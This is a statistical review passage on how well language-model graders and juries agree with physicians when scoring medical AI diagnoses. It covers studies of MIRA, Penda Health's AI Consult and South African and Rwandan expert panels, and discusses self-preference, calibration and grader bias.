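Rankings also avoid a problem with comparing scores. A grader that scores every answer generously can appear to favour its own, but it can't rank every answer first. In *CLExEval* (2026), a study of clinical reasoning, GPT-4o-mini gave its own answers an average score of 0.907, while other models gave them 0.856. General leniency could explain this gap, since GPT-4o-mini passed nearly half of the answers that the study's consensus had failed.

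A grader can also share the diagnosing system's tendencies even if it is a different model. Ansari and colleagues describe earlier work in which graders preferred AI-written clinical answers to human ones, mainly because of their length and wording. Long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. Choosing a grader from another company therefore removes only part of the risk of bias. The same may be true of using a jury of several models, which the South African study tested for self-preference.

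In these experiments, graders judged the overall quality of long answers. When a grader compares a short diagnosis with a reference, there is much less style to affect its judgment, so any bias is probably smaller.

### MIRA's diagnoses

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested for this bias in a study of MIRA, an AI agent that works in a simulated hospital record system. MIRA questions a simulated patient, orders tests, receives the real patient's results, and then gives a diagnosis and treatment plan. It runs mainly on GPT-4o. The 574 cases came from MIMIC, the collection that Microsoft used for its hospital cases, and covered eight conditions, including appendicitis and pneumonia.

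Four board-certified physicians used the same system to diagnose 311 of the patients, each taking about a quarter of them. They were right in 78.1% of cases, and MIRA was right in 87.8%. A second group of six physicians, four of them still in specialist training, scored 71.1%.

The grader compared each diagnosis with the one in the hospital record, using a short criterion such as "appendicitis". Its instructions, printed in Kather's supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, are lenient. For example, they accept gallstones in the bile duct "with possible cholecystitis" (an inflamed gallbladder) when the reference diagnosis is acute cholecystitis.

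To check the grader, a board-certified physician marked 200 diagnoses without knowing whether MIRA or a physician had made them. The grader agreed with this reviewer on 193, or 96.5%. Most disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, as when "possible lung infection or tumor progression" was compared with "pneumonia".

Physicians can reasonably differ on pairs like that, and only one physician did this check. As in the DiagAgent study, the agreement rate could depend heavily on who that physician was. A second physician's review of even 50 of the MIRA diagnoses would have given some idea of how many of the seven disagreements were the grader's mistakes.

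### McNemar's test on 37 patients

For 37 patients, the reviewer had marked both MIRA's diagnosis and a physician's. Ferber and colleagues used these pairs to test whether the grader was less reliable on one source than the other:

| | Grader and reviewer agree on the physician's diagnosis | Grader and reviewer disagree on the physician's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on MIRA's diagnosis | 34 | 1 |
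| They disagree on MIRA's diagnosis | 2 | 0 |

McNemar's test compares two yes-or-no results for the same patients. It excludes the 34 patients for whom the grader and reviewer agreed on both diagnoses, because they show no difference between the two sources. That leaves three discordant pairs. The grader and reviewer disagreed only on MIRA's diagnosis in two of them and only on the physician's in the third.

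If the grader is equally reliable on both sources, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way. The P value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. The three pairs split two to one, which is as even as three can split, so P = 1.00. If all three had gone the same way, P would have been 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25, far above the 0.05 threshold. The test therefore could not have found a significant difference with only three discordant pairs. It would need at least six, and six would all have to go the same way, giving P = 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03.

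A large bias could therefore go unnoticed. If the grader wrongly passed 10% of MIRA's diagnoses and made no mistakes on the physicians', that would account for MIRA's entire 9.7-point lead over the board-certified physicians. But 37 pairs would contain about four such mistakes on average, and six or more only 16% of the time. Researchers would need about 80 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting even this simple kind of bias. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of discordant pairs might limit the test's power.

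The test also does not distinguish mistakes that favour MIRA from mistakes that favour the physician, and more pairs would not fix this. Suppose the grader wrongly passed MIRA's diagnosis for five patients and wrongly failed the physician's diagnosis for five others. The discordant pairs would split five to five and P would again be 1.00, even though the grader had given MIRA a 27-point advantage.

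### Which way the mistakes went

The full set of 200 diagnoses is more informative. The supplement reports agreement, sensitivity and specificity separately for MIRA and the physicians, and these counts reproduce all of the published rates:

| | MIRA's diagnoses | Physicians' diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and reviewer both pass | 58 | 55 |
| False passes | 2 | 1 |
| False fails | 3 | 1 |
| Grader and reviewer both fail | 41 | 39 |
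| Total | 104 | 96 |
| Agreement rate | 95.2% | 97.9% |

The grader passed 60 of MIRA's diagnoses and the reviewer passed 61. Each passed 56 of the physicians' diagnoses. The grader was slightly less reliable on MIRA's answers but showed no sign of favouring them.

The results are harder to apply to all 311 patients because the sample contains far more wrong diagnoses than the full study. The reviewer accepted only 59% of MIRA's diagnoses in the sample. If the researchers picked diagnoses by the grader's verdict, the error rates among its passes and fails apply to the full study, and MIRA's corrected lead would be about 8 points. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity apply instead, the lead would be about 13 points. Both figures assume that the grader treats the board-certified physicians' diagnoses the same way as the physicians' diagnoses in the sample. MIRA still leads in both cases,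 but the error rates are uncertain because they are based on so few mistakes.

The evidence is weaker for treatment. MIRA followed guidelines an average of 35 percentage points more often than the board-certified physicians, and the same reviewer agreed with the grader on 94.5% of 256 treatment decisions. But the test for whether the grader wrongly passed one source's decisions more often than the other's used only five pairs.

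### AI advice in Nairobi's clinics

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied a less direct form of the problem, in which clinicians made all the diagnoses and some had help from an AI tool. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, developed the tool, AI Consult. It runs on GPT-4o, reads the clinician's notes during a visit, and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, although its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

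A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the care from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. For 1,387 of the visits, two physicians gave independent ratings. Their diagnosis scores were within one point of each other 69% of the time. Their agreement on whether there was an error was low, with a kappa of 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment.

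The published results imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in about half. Kappa can be lower when errors are rare, but they weren't rare here. At these rates, a kappa of 0.23 means that in roughly one visit in three, two physicians disagreed about whether there was a diagnostic error.

Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and o3 rate the visits using the physicians' instructions. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool, with 95% intervals in brackets:

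| | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22–41) | 47% (43–50) | 46% (43–50) |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1–19) | 10% (7–13) | 14% (10–18) |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24) | 19% (16–23) | 16% (13–20) |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18) | 22% (19–24) | 19% (17–21) |

For diagnosis, the gap between 16% and 19% is well within sampling error, and o3's figure is almost the same as the physicians'. The gaps are larger in history-taking and treatment, where GPT-4.1's intervals don't overlap with the physicians'.

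Overall agreement did not reveal this. GPT-4.1 and a physician scored history-taking within one point of each other 87% of the time, compared with 78% for two physicians. This measure is lenient, because a rater that gave every visit a 3 would be within one point of every 2, 3 and 4.

### Does GPT-4.1 reward the tool's advice?

One explanation is that the AI raters and the tool use the same criteria. Korom and colleagues raise this possibility and connect it to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. When AI Consult shows a red alert, the clinician may add whatever GPT-4o flagged as missing. GPT-4.1 and o3, from the same company, may then give the note credit for including it.

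This would have a similar effect to self-preference, though it isn't strictly the same because clinicians wrote the notes. The notes did get longer, and by the end of the study the median was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. The AI raters and the physicians differed most on history-taking, where a fuller note can most easily be mistaken for better care.

Even a small bias could exaggerate the tool's benefit. Physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. If GPT-4.1 matched the first figure but missed the errors in five of every 100 visits with the tool, its ratings would show a relative reduction of about 22%.

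### Do noisy ratings hide a real benefit?

The other explanation is that the benefit was really as large as GPT-4.1 found, and inconsistent ratings by physicians made it look smaller. Suppose the true error rate is 30% without the tool and 24% with it, a reduction of 20%. A physician who catches every error but also flags 15% of the sound visits would report

0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 40.5% without the tool

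0.24 + 0.15 × 0.76 = 35.4% with the tool

which is a reduction of only 13%. The false alarms add a similar number of errors to both groups, so the real difference becomes a smaller share of the total. Missed errors don't have this effect. If the physician missed a third of the errors in each group and raised no false alarms, the rates would be 20% and 16%, still a 20% reduction.

This kind of noise could explain the whole gap for treatment. If physicians caught 72% of treatment errors, wrongly flagged 23% of sound visits and made their mistakes independently, a true reduction of 22% would be measured as 13%. Those rates would also produce the physicians' low kappa.

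But this works only if GPT-4.1 raises far fewer false alarms than the physicians do, and its agreement with them doesn't suggest that it is much more accurate. For history-taking, the kappa between two physicians was 0.26. If their mistakes were independent, a perfect rater would have a kappa of about √0.26 ≈ 0.51 with any one of them. GPT-4.1's was 0.28 and o3's was 0.31. Those figures could be low partly because the models flag errors more or less often than physicians do. Still, they look more like the results of a rater about as noisy as a physician, and that much noise would shrink GPT-4.1's estimate of the benefit too. Noise probably explains some of the gap, but shared habits likely do as well, especially for history-taking.

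### How to tell the explanations apart

The most direct test would be to have five or more physicians rate each visit and take a majority vote, which would remove many of the random false alarms. The physicians' figure for treatment should then rise from 13% towards 22% if noise is the explanation, or stay closer to 13% if GPT-4.1 is biased.

Researchers could run a rough version of this test on the 1,387 visits with two ratings by counting an error only when both physicians flagged it. Under the noise rates above, the reduction would rise to about 18%, but 1,387 visits are too few to distinguish that reliably from 13%.

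Researchers could also change the notes without changing the care they describe. They could add harmless detail to notes from clinicians without the tool, or put every note in the same format, as the Boston researchers did with their lists of diagnoses. If GPT-4.1 then found fewer errors, it would be responding to how the notes were written. Using a grader from another company would show whether the effect is specific to OpenAI's models, but not whether language models in general share it.

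Patient outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes, but so far they are inconclusive. In the Penda study, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better eight days later, compared with 4.3% of patients whose clinicians did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed this with a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics in 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

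Experts also reviewed 2,000 of the trial's notes, and epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the review was blinded. The odds that they judged a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. Human reviewers therefore saw a clear benefit too, so the improvement is unlikely to be only an artefact of grading by related models. But the experts also judged written notes, and fuller notes may have impressed them too.

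### Penda's audit of 100 cases

Penda had checked an earlier version of the tool in 2024. Its own quality team reviewed 100 randomly selected cases and scored the tool's advice from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team found no harmful advice and gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. The remaining case had too little documentation to assess.

By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the tool's advice could still have been harmful. Across Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be as many as 12,000 visits with harmful advice. This limit holds only if the reviewers, who worked for the organization developing the tool, recognized all the harmful advice they saw. It also applies only to the earlier version, which gave advice when a clinician asked for it. Penda redesigned the tool before the 2025 study so that it checked every visit automatically.

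Of 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts, the later trial's experts judged 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so, or 4.2% in total. If the tool had given clearly unsafe or inappropriate advice at the same 1.1% rate in 2024, a sample of 99 outputs would have contained none about a third of the time. At the combined rate of 4.2%, a sample of 99 would have contained no advice of either kind only about 1% of the time. The difference could come from the new version of the tool, from looking only at red alerts, or from Penda's team being more lenient than the trial's experts. Having the trial's experts score the original 99 outputs would test whether Penda's team was more lenient.

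## A jury of three models against expert panels in South Africa

The Penda study used GPT-4.1 and o3 as separate raters. Researchers can also combine several models into a jury and average their scores or take a majority vote, in the hope that one model's quirks will affect the result less. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) found that a jury of smaller models outperformed a single large grader at less than a seventh of the cost.

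*MedHELM* (2025), a benchmark of medical tasks, checked its jury against 20 clinicians. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. These figures can't show whether the jury was too harsh, because the MedHELM researchers first rescaled each rater's scores to remove differences in strictness.

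Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) did measure strictness in *Can LLMs Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning*. They compared a jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 with panels of specialists on 300 cases from a large public hospital in Johannesburg.

### Two specialists for every case

The cases come from the VALID project, which *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. The researchers selected 300 cases from 539 patient records. They drew 139 at random, with some balancing across types of disease, and chose the other 161 because AI models disagreed most with the ward doctors' recorded diagnosis. The set therefore contains a larger share of disputed cases than the hospital normally sees.

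Each panel had two senior specialists, in either internal medicine or paediatrics. Each specialist read the notes, test results and scans independently, then the two met and agreed on a reference diagnosis. Next they recorded whether they agreed with the ward's diagnosis. Finally, they scored one randomly chosen AI diagnosis of the same patient. They also scored the ward's diagnosis in 30 cases, for a total of 330 scored diagnoses.

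The panels used four scales, each from 1 to 5:

- diagnosis: how well it matches the reference diagnosis
- differential: how well the list of possible diagnoses at admission matches the panel's list
- reasoning: how well the explanation matches the panel's
- safety: how safe the patient would be if doctors acted on this diagnosis instead of the panel's, with 1 the most dangerous

The three models scored the same diagnoses, and the jury's score was their average. They received the panel's conclusions and the conclusions they were scoring, but not the patient's records. (Bassett and colleagues write that the jury did not receive the panel's reasoning, but it could hardly have scored the reasoning scale without it.)

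Second panels of specialists then re-scored 30 randomly chosen AI diagnoses with the same limited information. They had no part in the first scoring, so their agreement with it is a fair standard to compare the jury against.

### Stricter scores in a similar order

The jury gave much lower scores than the first panels, by 0.89 points for diagnosis, 1.27 for the differential, 1.00 for reasoning and 0.93 for safety. The second panels also gave lower scores than the first, by 0.10 to 0.67 points, although with 30 diagnoses only the gap for reasoning is clearly more than chance. Grading without the patient's records may make any grader somewhat stricter, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the jury's lower scores.

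Automated graders often give lower scores than people do. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 grader setups with workers' ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks, and 29 of them gave lower scores than the workers on average.

Because of this strictness, the jury's models matched the first panel's score exactly for only 20% to 32% of diagnoses. The second panels matched it exactly for 30% to 37%, or 9 to 11 of their 30 diagnoses.

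Spearman's correlation ignores strictness and compares only the order of the scores. It is 1 if two graders put the diagnoses in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. A grader that always scored one point below the panel would still get a 1. The table shows Spearman's correlation and weighted kappa, both measured against the first panels:

| | Diagnosis | Differential | Reasoning | Safety |
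|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman: jury, all 330 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Spearman: jury, the shared 30 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Spearman: second panels, the shared 30 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Kappa: jury, all 330 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Kappa: jury, the shared 30 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Kappa: second panels, the shared 30 | 0.41 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The jury's figures for the shared 30 are approximate, calculated by adding the published average difference between the jury and the second panels to the second panels' own figures. They matter because the main comparison in both papers compares the jury's results on 330 diagnoses with the second panels' results on 30. For diagnosis, that comparison gives the jury a lead of 0.28 in rank agreement, but its lead on the same cases was about 0.12.

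Rouillard and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 30 diagnoses to test how robust these leads were. The jury had the better rank agreement in 76% of resamples for diagnosis, 86% for the differential, 90% for safety and 99.7% for reasoning. Only the reasoning result would pass a conventional significance test. The jury's kappa was slightly higher than the second panels' on every scale except diagnosis, where it was slightly lower. The jury therefore seems to rank diagnoses about as well as another panel would, and probably better on reasoning.

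This doesn't mean the jury knows more medicine. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how AI models support people in crisis, reports a kappa of 0.73 between its jury and individual clinicians, compared with 0.64 between the clinicians. It does not treat this as a sign of greater expertise, because the jury's verdict is a majority vote of three models. That jury also scored best against the clinicians' labels out of 455 combinations, and picking the winner this way tends to inflate its score.

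### Calibration by isotonic regression

If a grader ranks diagnoses well but scores them too low, its scores can be converted to the panel's scale. Rouillard and colleagues did this with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting conversion that never reverses the grader's ranking.

Suppose a model and a panel have both scored ten diagnoses:

| Model's score | Panel's scores | Panel's average | Calibrated score |
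|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

1. Group the diagnoses by the model's score and average the panel's scores in each group.
2. Look for an average that falls as the model's score rises. Here it falls from 4.0 to 3.3 between the model's 2s and 3s.
3. Merge those two groups and average all five panel scores: (4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 3.6.
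4. Repeat until no average falls, then use the results to convert new scores. A new diagnosis that the model scores 3 becomes a 3.6.

Calibration raised the model's average score from 2.8 to 3.7, the same as the panel's. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that the averages always match on the data used to fit the conversion. Giving all ten diagnoses a 3.7 would also have made them match, so the match is no evidence that the calibrated scores are any good.

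Rouillard and colleagues fitted 12 conversions, one for each model on each scale, and tested them by five-fold cross-validation. They split the 330 diagnoses into five parts, fitted the conversions on four and applied them to the fifth, then repeated this until every part had been the test set. The test diagnoses were therefore always held out. The table shows the jury's root mean squared error, a measure of its typical distance from the panel's score that gives large misses extra weight:

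| | Before calibration | After adding a constant | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 1.37 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| Differential | 1.72 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| Reasoning | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| Safety | 1.67 | 1.39 | 1.33 |

The middle column, which is not in the paper, shows the error left after adding the jury's average shortfall to every score. For diagnosis, this error is √(1.37² − 0.89²) ≈ 1.04. Most of the improvement therefore comes from correcting the jury's overall strictness, and the more elaborate method adds only a little.

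Kappa also rose, from 0.44 to 0.54 for diagnosis and by between 0.03 and 0.17 on the other scales. Rank agreement hardly changed, as expected, because the method preserves order.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) warns against isotonic regression when a jury's combined scores take few distinct values, because it can overfit. Overfitting is unlikely to be a serious problem here, since each conversion has at most five levels, is fitted to about 264 diagnoses, and has a similar shape in every fold.

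A bigger concern is that the held-out diagnoses came from the same hospital, panels and AI models as the rest. The researchers then applied the conversions to about 3,000 other diagnoses, including those of ten newer or leading AI models. Among the 330 diagnoses the panels had scored, many came from older models such as GPT-4o Mini, but none came from four of these ten, including the top-ranked GPT-5.1. A more demanding test would hold out every diagnosis from one AI model, such as the 54 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fit the conversions on the others.

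Calibrated scores are also a poor way to count dangerous diagnoses. Each is an average, so extreme scores mostly disappear, just as the panel's lowest score of 2 became 2.5 in the example. Bassett and colleagues found that 22% of the ward's diagnoses fell below their threshold for serious risk before calibration and under 2% did afterwards, even though they had raised the threshold from 2 to 2.5. Calibration caused this drop, so a hospital that wants to find dangerous diagnoses should not rely on the calibrated figure.

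### Severe errors and two diagnoses

A grader makes a severe error when the first panel rates a diagnosis as dangerous (a safety score of 1 or 2) and the grader scores it at least three points higher. The jury's severe error rate was 4.2%, which Rouillard and colleagues call significantly lower than the second panels' 16.7%.

The error rates for Opus, Gemini, o3 and the jury were 5.3%, 7.4%, 3.2% and 4.2%, which match 5, 7, 3 and 4 errors out of 95 diagnoses. The second panels' 16.7% could be 1 out of 6, 2 out of 12 or 5 out of 30, but the paper's list of nine severe errors includes only two diagnoses that the second panels scored, which rules out 5 out of 30.

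The paper also gives a 96.3% probability that the second panels' true rate is higher than the jury's. Repeating that calculation gives 96.4% with 2 out of 12 and 94.8% with 1 out of 6, so 2 out of 12 fits better.

The claim therefore rests on two diagnoses. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 2% to 10% for the jury and from 5% to 45% for the second panels. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives P ≈ 0.13, so the difference is not statistically significant.

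The comparison is closer still on the 12 diagnoses that both groups scored. At least one of the jury's models made an error on eight of the nine listed diagnoses, so only a second panel can have made the error on the ninth. If the second panels made two severe errors on those 12 diagnoses, the jury made at most one.

The jury's strictness gives it another advantage, because a grader can make a severe error only by scoring a diagnosis too high. A useless grader that gave every diagnosis a 1 would never make a severe error. The jury's safety scores were 0.93 points below the first panels', while the second panels' were 0.10 below. A fairer comparison would first raise the jury's scores to the panels' average level, and would also count the safe diagnoses that each grader scored as dangerous.

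### Why averaging did not help

Averaging removes errors best when graders make them independently. The three models made 5, 7 and 3 severe errors on 95 diagnoses, and two or more of them made the same severe error on five diagnoses. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such overlap would be expected. Averaging the three models still left four severe errors, one more than o3's three.

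Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, describes a way to measure the problem. If k graders make errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent graders. Kohli had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. On the main dataset r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the jury by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

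Adding more models barely helps. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied only about two independent votes by the same kind of measure.

After calibration, the individual models' typical error for diagnosis was 1.04 to 1.06 points. If their errors were independent, averaging the three would have reduced this to about 0.6, but the jury's typical error was 1.00. By this rough calculation, the three models together were worth only about 1.1 independent graders.

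That figure is probably too pessimistic, because some of the shared error comes from the panels. When a panel gives an odd score, all three models appear to be wrong in the same direction. Researchers would need several panels' scores for each diagnosis to separate the panels' errors from the models'.

Averaging the models' scores ranked the cases slightly more as the panels did, raising Spearman's correlation for diagnosis from about 0.65 to 0.68. But before calibration, the jury had a lower kappa than any of its three members on all four scales. This may be because an average reaches 5 only when nearly all the models give a 5, so strict models look even stricter as a jury. Using o3 alone would have been cheaper and, on these raw scores, would have agreed more closely with the panels.

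### When the panel was wrong or knew more

Rouillard and colleagues describe five of the nine severe errors, and in most of them the jury's models had not simply missed an obvious danger:

- In two cases, the panel had noticed problems with the CT or MRI reports, which the models did not receive.
- In another, the patient had a stroke at a young age, which the panel thought called for different management. The models were not told the patient's age.
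- In a fourth, the panel gave a low safety score because it thought the AI had missed tuberculosis. The AI had in fact listed tuberculosis, so the panel was wrong.
- In the last, the models gave a high score because the final diagnosis was right. The panel was worried about mistakes in the differential, and the instructions didn't explain how much weight to give each.

Adding the patient's age and clearer instructions would be easy. Supplying the missing scan information would be harder, because a grader that reads the full records costs more and may start diagnosing the patient itself.

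The tuberculosis case also shows that a severe error can be the panel's mistake. Bassett and colleagues looked for more such mistakes by having the two most senior panels reconsider 20 cases where the AI models disagreed most with the original panel. The jury then scored everyone against the senior panels' diagnoses. The original panels averaged 2.57, and nine of the ten AI models scored higher than them. GPT-5.1 averaged 3.29.

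This is good evidence that some of the reference diagnoses were wrong, but we can't tell much from it about how many. The researchers chose the 20 cases because the original panels were especially likely to be wrong in them. The senior panels could also see the AI's diagnoses, which may have influenced them. Reviewing a random 20 of the 300 cases without the earlier diagnoses would better show the panels' usual error rate.

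### Self-preference and the ward doctors

The jury's models came from the same companies as most of the AI systems they scored, so the researchers tested for self-preference. They estimated how much higher a jury model scored diagnoses from its own company's systems, after allowing for differences between cases and between graders. The largest effect was 0.041 points, and all four 95% intervals included zero.

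Even an effect at the top of those intervals, about 0.08 points, would raise the jury's average by less than 0.03, because only one of the three models on the jury shares a company with any given system. That is smaller than GPT-5.1's lead over the next-best model, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 points across the four scales.

The test can't detect a bias that all three models share, such as a tendency to give higher scores to the fuller notes that AI systems write. Such a bias could affect the comparison with the ward doctors, whose notes often lacked a structured differential or any explanation. Calibration would not remove the bias, because it converts a given score the same way whether a doctor or an AI wrote the diagnosis.

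The researchers could check this with data they already have, by comparing the jury's strictness on the 30 ward diagnoses the panels scored with its strictness on the 300 AI diagnoses. With 30 ward diagnoses, they could measure the difference to within about 0.4 points. The worst AI model led the ward by about 0.4 points in the raw combined score and the best by about 0.85, so the check could reveal a bias large enough to cast doubt on the smaller leads.

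### Choosing cases for expert review

The jury also helped choose cases for the panels. It scored the AI models' diagnoses against the ward's diagnosis. A low safety score meant that treating the patient as the AI models suggested could be dangerous if the ward was right, but it could also mean that the ward was wrong. The researchers sent the 161 cases with the lowest scores to the panels.

The panels disagreed with the ward's diagnosis in 137 of the 300 cases, and disagreement became steadily more likely as the jury's safety score fell. Using the jury's scores to choose cases for specialist review is therefore promising. The jury only has to rank the cases correctly, so strict scoring does no harm, and a specialist still makes the final decision. The panels judged the ward's diagnosis before they scored the AI's, which should have limited the AI's influence on them.

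The method will miss a ward's mistake if the AI models repeat it, much as the Doctronic review missed false matches. The 139 randomly drawn cases include patients for whom the ward and the AI models agreed, so the panels' verdicts on those patients could show how many ward errors the jury would have missed.

### Is the jury a reliable proxy?

Rouillard and colleagues conclude that a calibrated jury "can serve as a trustworthy and reliable proxy" for expert clinicians in benchmarking medical AI. The evidence is strongest for ranking AI systems. Before calibration, the jury's ranking of the eight systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.78 with the panels' ranking, which means the two agreed on the order of about 25 of the 28 possible pairs. Averaging hundreds of scores also tends to cancel out the random errors in individual scores.

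The jury is much less reliable for a single patient. Even after calibration, its typical error was at least one point, and 1.33 points for safety, so it can't dependably tell a risky diagnosis from a fairly safe one. When the same model scored each of three diagnoses 30 times, the scores usually varied by about half a point or less, but this consistency doesn't show that the scores are correct.

Testing the claim that the jury matches or outperforms human experts requires more human scores. With only 30 diagnoses re-scored, the 95% interval for the second panels' rank agreement on diagnosis is 0.07 to 0.67, which includes the jury's figure on the same cases. Re-scoring all 300 AI diagnoses would narrow the interval to about ±0.1. The original panels cost about $40 per case, and re-scoring takes less work because nobody has to read the records, so re-scoring the other 270 would probably cost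 less than $11,000.

More scores from Johannesburg wouldn't show how the jury performs elsewhere. Specialists at another hospital may be stricter or disagree about different things, and a conversion fitted to the Johannesburg panels would then give the wrong scores. Researchers could test this by having local panels score a few hundred diagnoses and comparing those scores with the jury's, adjusted using the existing conversions, before fitting new ones.

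## Grading more than the diagnosis: Rwanda and the rubric benchmarks

The South African jury scored reasoning and safety as well as diagnoses. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) went further, with 11 criteria that included possible harm, fit with local conditions and demographic bias. Five language models and six Rwandan clinicians scored answers to questions from community health workers, who provide basic care where they live. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on four of the 11 criteria. The October 2025 preprint reported the same result.

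### Eleven criteria in Rwanda

The questions, answers and clinicians' scores came from *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, which compared five AI models with local clinicians. The researchers drew 524 questions at random from 5,422. Each question had up to six answers, one of them from a clinician, for a total of about 3,000 answers to grade.

The six graders were general practitioners at a district hospital, with three to five years' experience. They worked in two groups of three, each grading half of the questions. In each group, two clinicians scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and the third led a discussion of any scores more than a point apart. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the clinicians could not settle their differences. Nobody recorded the original scores, so we can't tell how much the discussions changed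 them.

Williams and colleagues then estimated the average score that each model and the clinicians would give on each criterion. A model counted as equivalent if there was at least a 95% probability that its average was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. The last column of the table shows the factor by which the odds of a higher score were multiplied for each standard deviation of extra length, so 1 would mean no effect.

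| Grader | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Overall tendency | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Close to the clinicians | 2.57 |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | – | – | 1.20 |

Claude's four criteria did not include irrelevant content or demographic bias. Every model except GPT-5 was too lenient on irrelevant content, and no model matched the clinicians on demographic bias.

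A weighted jury of Claude, Gemini and MedGemma matched the clinicians on five criteria. But the researchers had chosen the weights to fit the clinicians' average scores on the same answers, so the jury might not match them on the extra criterion when grading new answers. A simple average of all five models matched the clinicians on only one criterion.

### Matching the average score

As with the Google grader's totals, matching averages don't show agreement on individual answers, and here that agreement was low. Weighted kappa averaged 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two models. The clinicians had already discussed their larger differences, which probably raised their kappa.

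Claude's scores were the closest to the clinicians' overall, but it gave much more credit for length than they did, even though its instructions said to ignore length. Longer answers may well be better, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the clinicians scored the same answers. Claude could therefore match the clinicians on this mix of answers and still overrate a new system that writes longer ones.

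The German audit by Pakull and colleagues suggests that graders' tolerance of extra text depends on the kind of document. On summaries of clinical reports, the graders' scores differed most from the experts' on succinctness, by 1.05 to 1.40 points on average. On summaries of nursing notes, their succinctness scores were as close to the experts' as the experts' were to one another. So even a check of one criterion in one language may not hold for another kind of text.

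### Demographic bias and Kinyarwanda

All five models gave almost every answer in the Rwandan study a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, while the clinicians marked some answers down. The clinicians may have noticed assumptions that the models missed, or they may have understood the criterion differently. Researchers could find out by adding a known bias to otherwise good answers, such as advice that changes with the patient's ethnicity for no medical reason, and checking whether the scores fall.

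The clinicians graded 416 of the questions in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. MedGemma's average distance from the clinicians was 0.24 points larger in Kinyarwanda than in English, which is more than the equivalence margin. The distance was also larger for GPT-5 (by 0.12 points), Gemini (0.10) and Claude (0.05), though Gemini's interval included zero. GPT-OSS was 0.13 points closer to the clinicians in Kinyarwanda.

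Language may not be the only reason for these changes. The two sets contained different questions, and one of the answering models, Meditron, could not write in Kinyarwanda, so the mix of answers also differed. A cleaner test would have the same clinicians and models score translations of the same answers.

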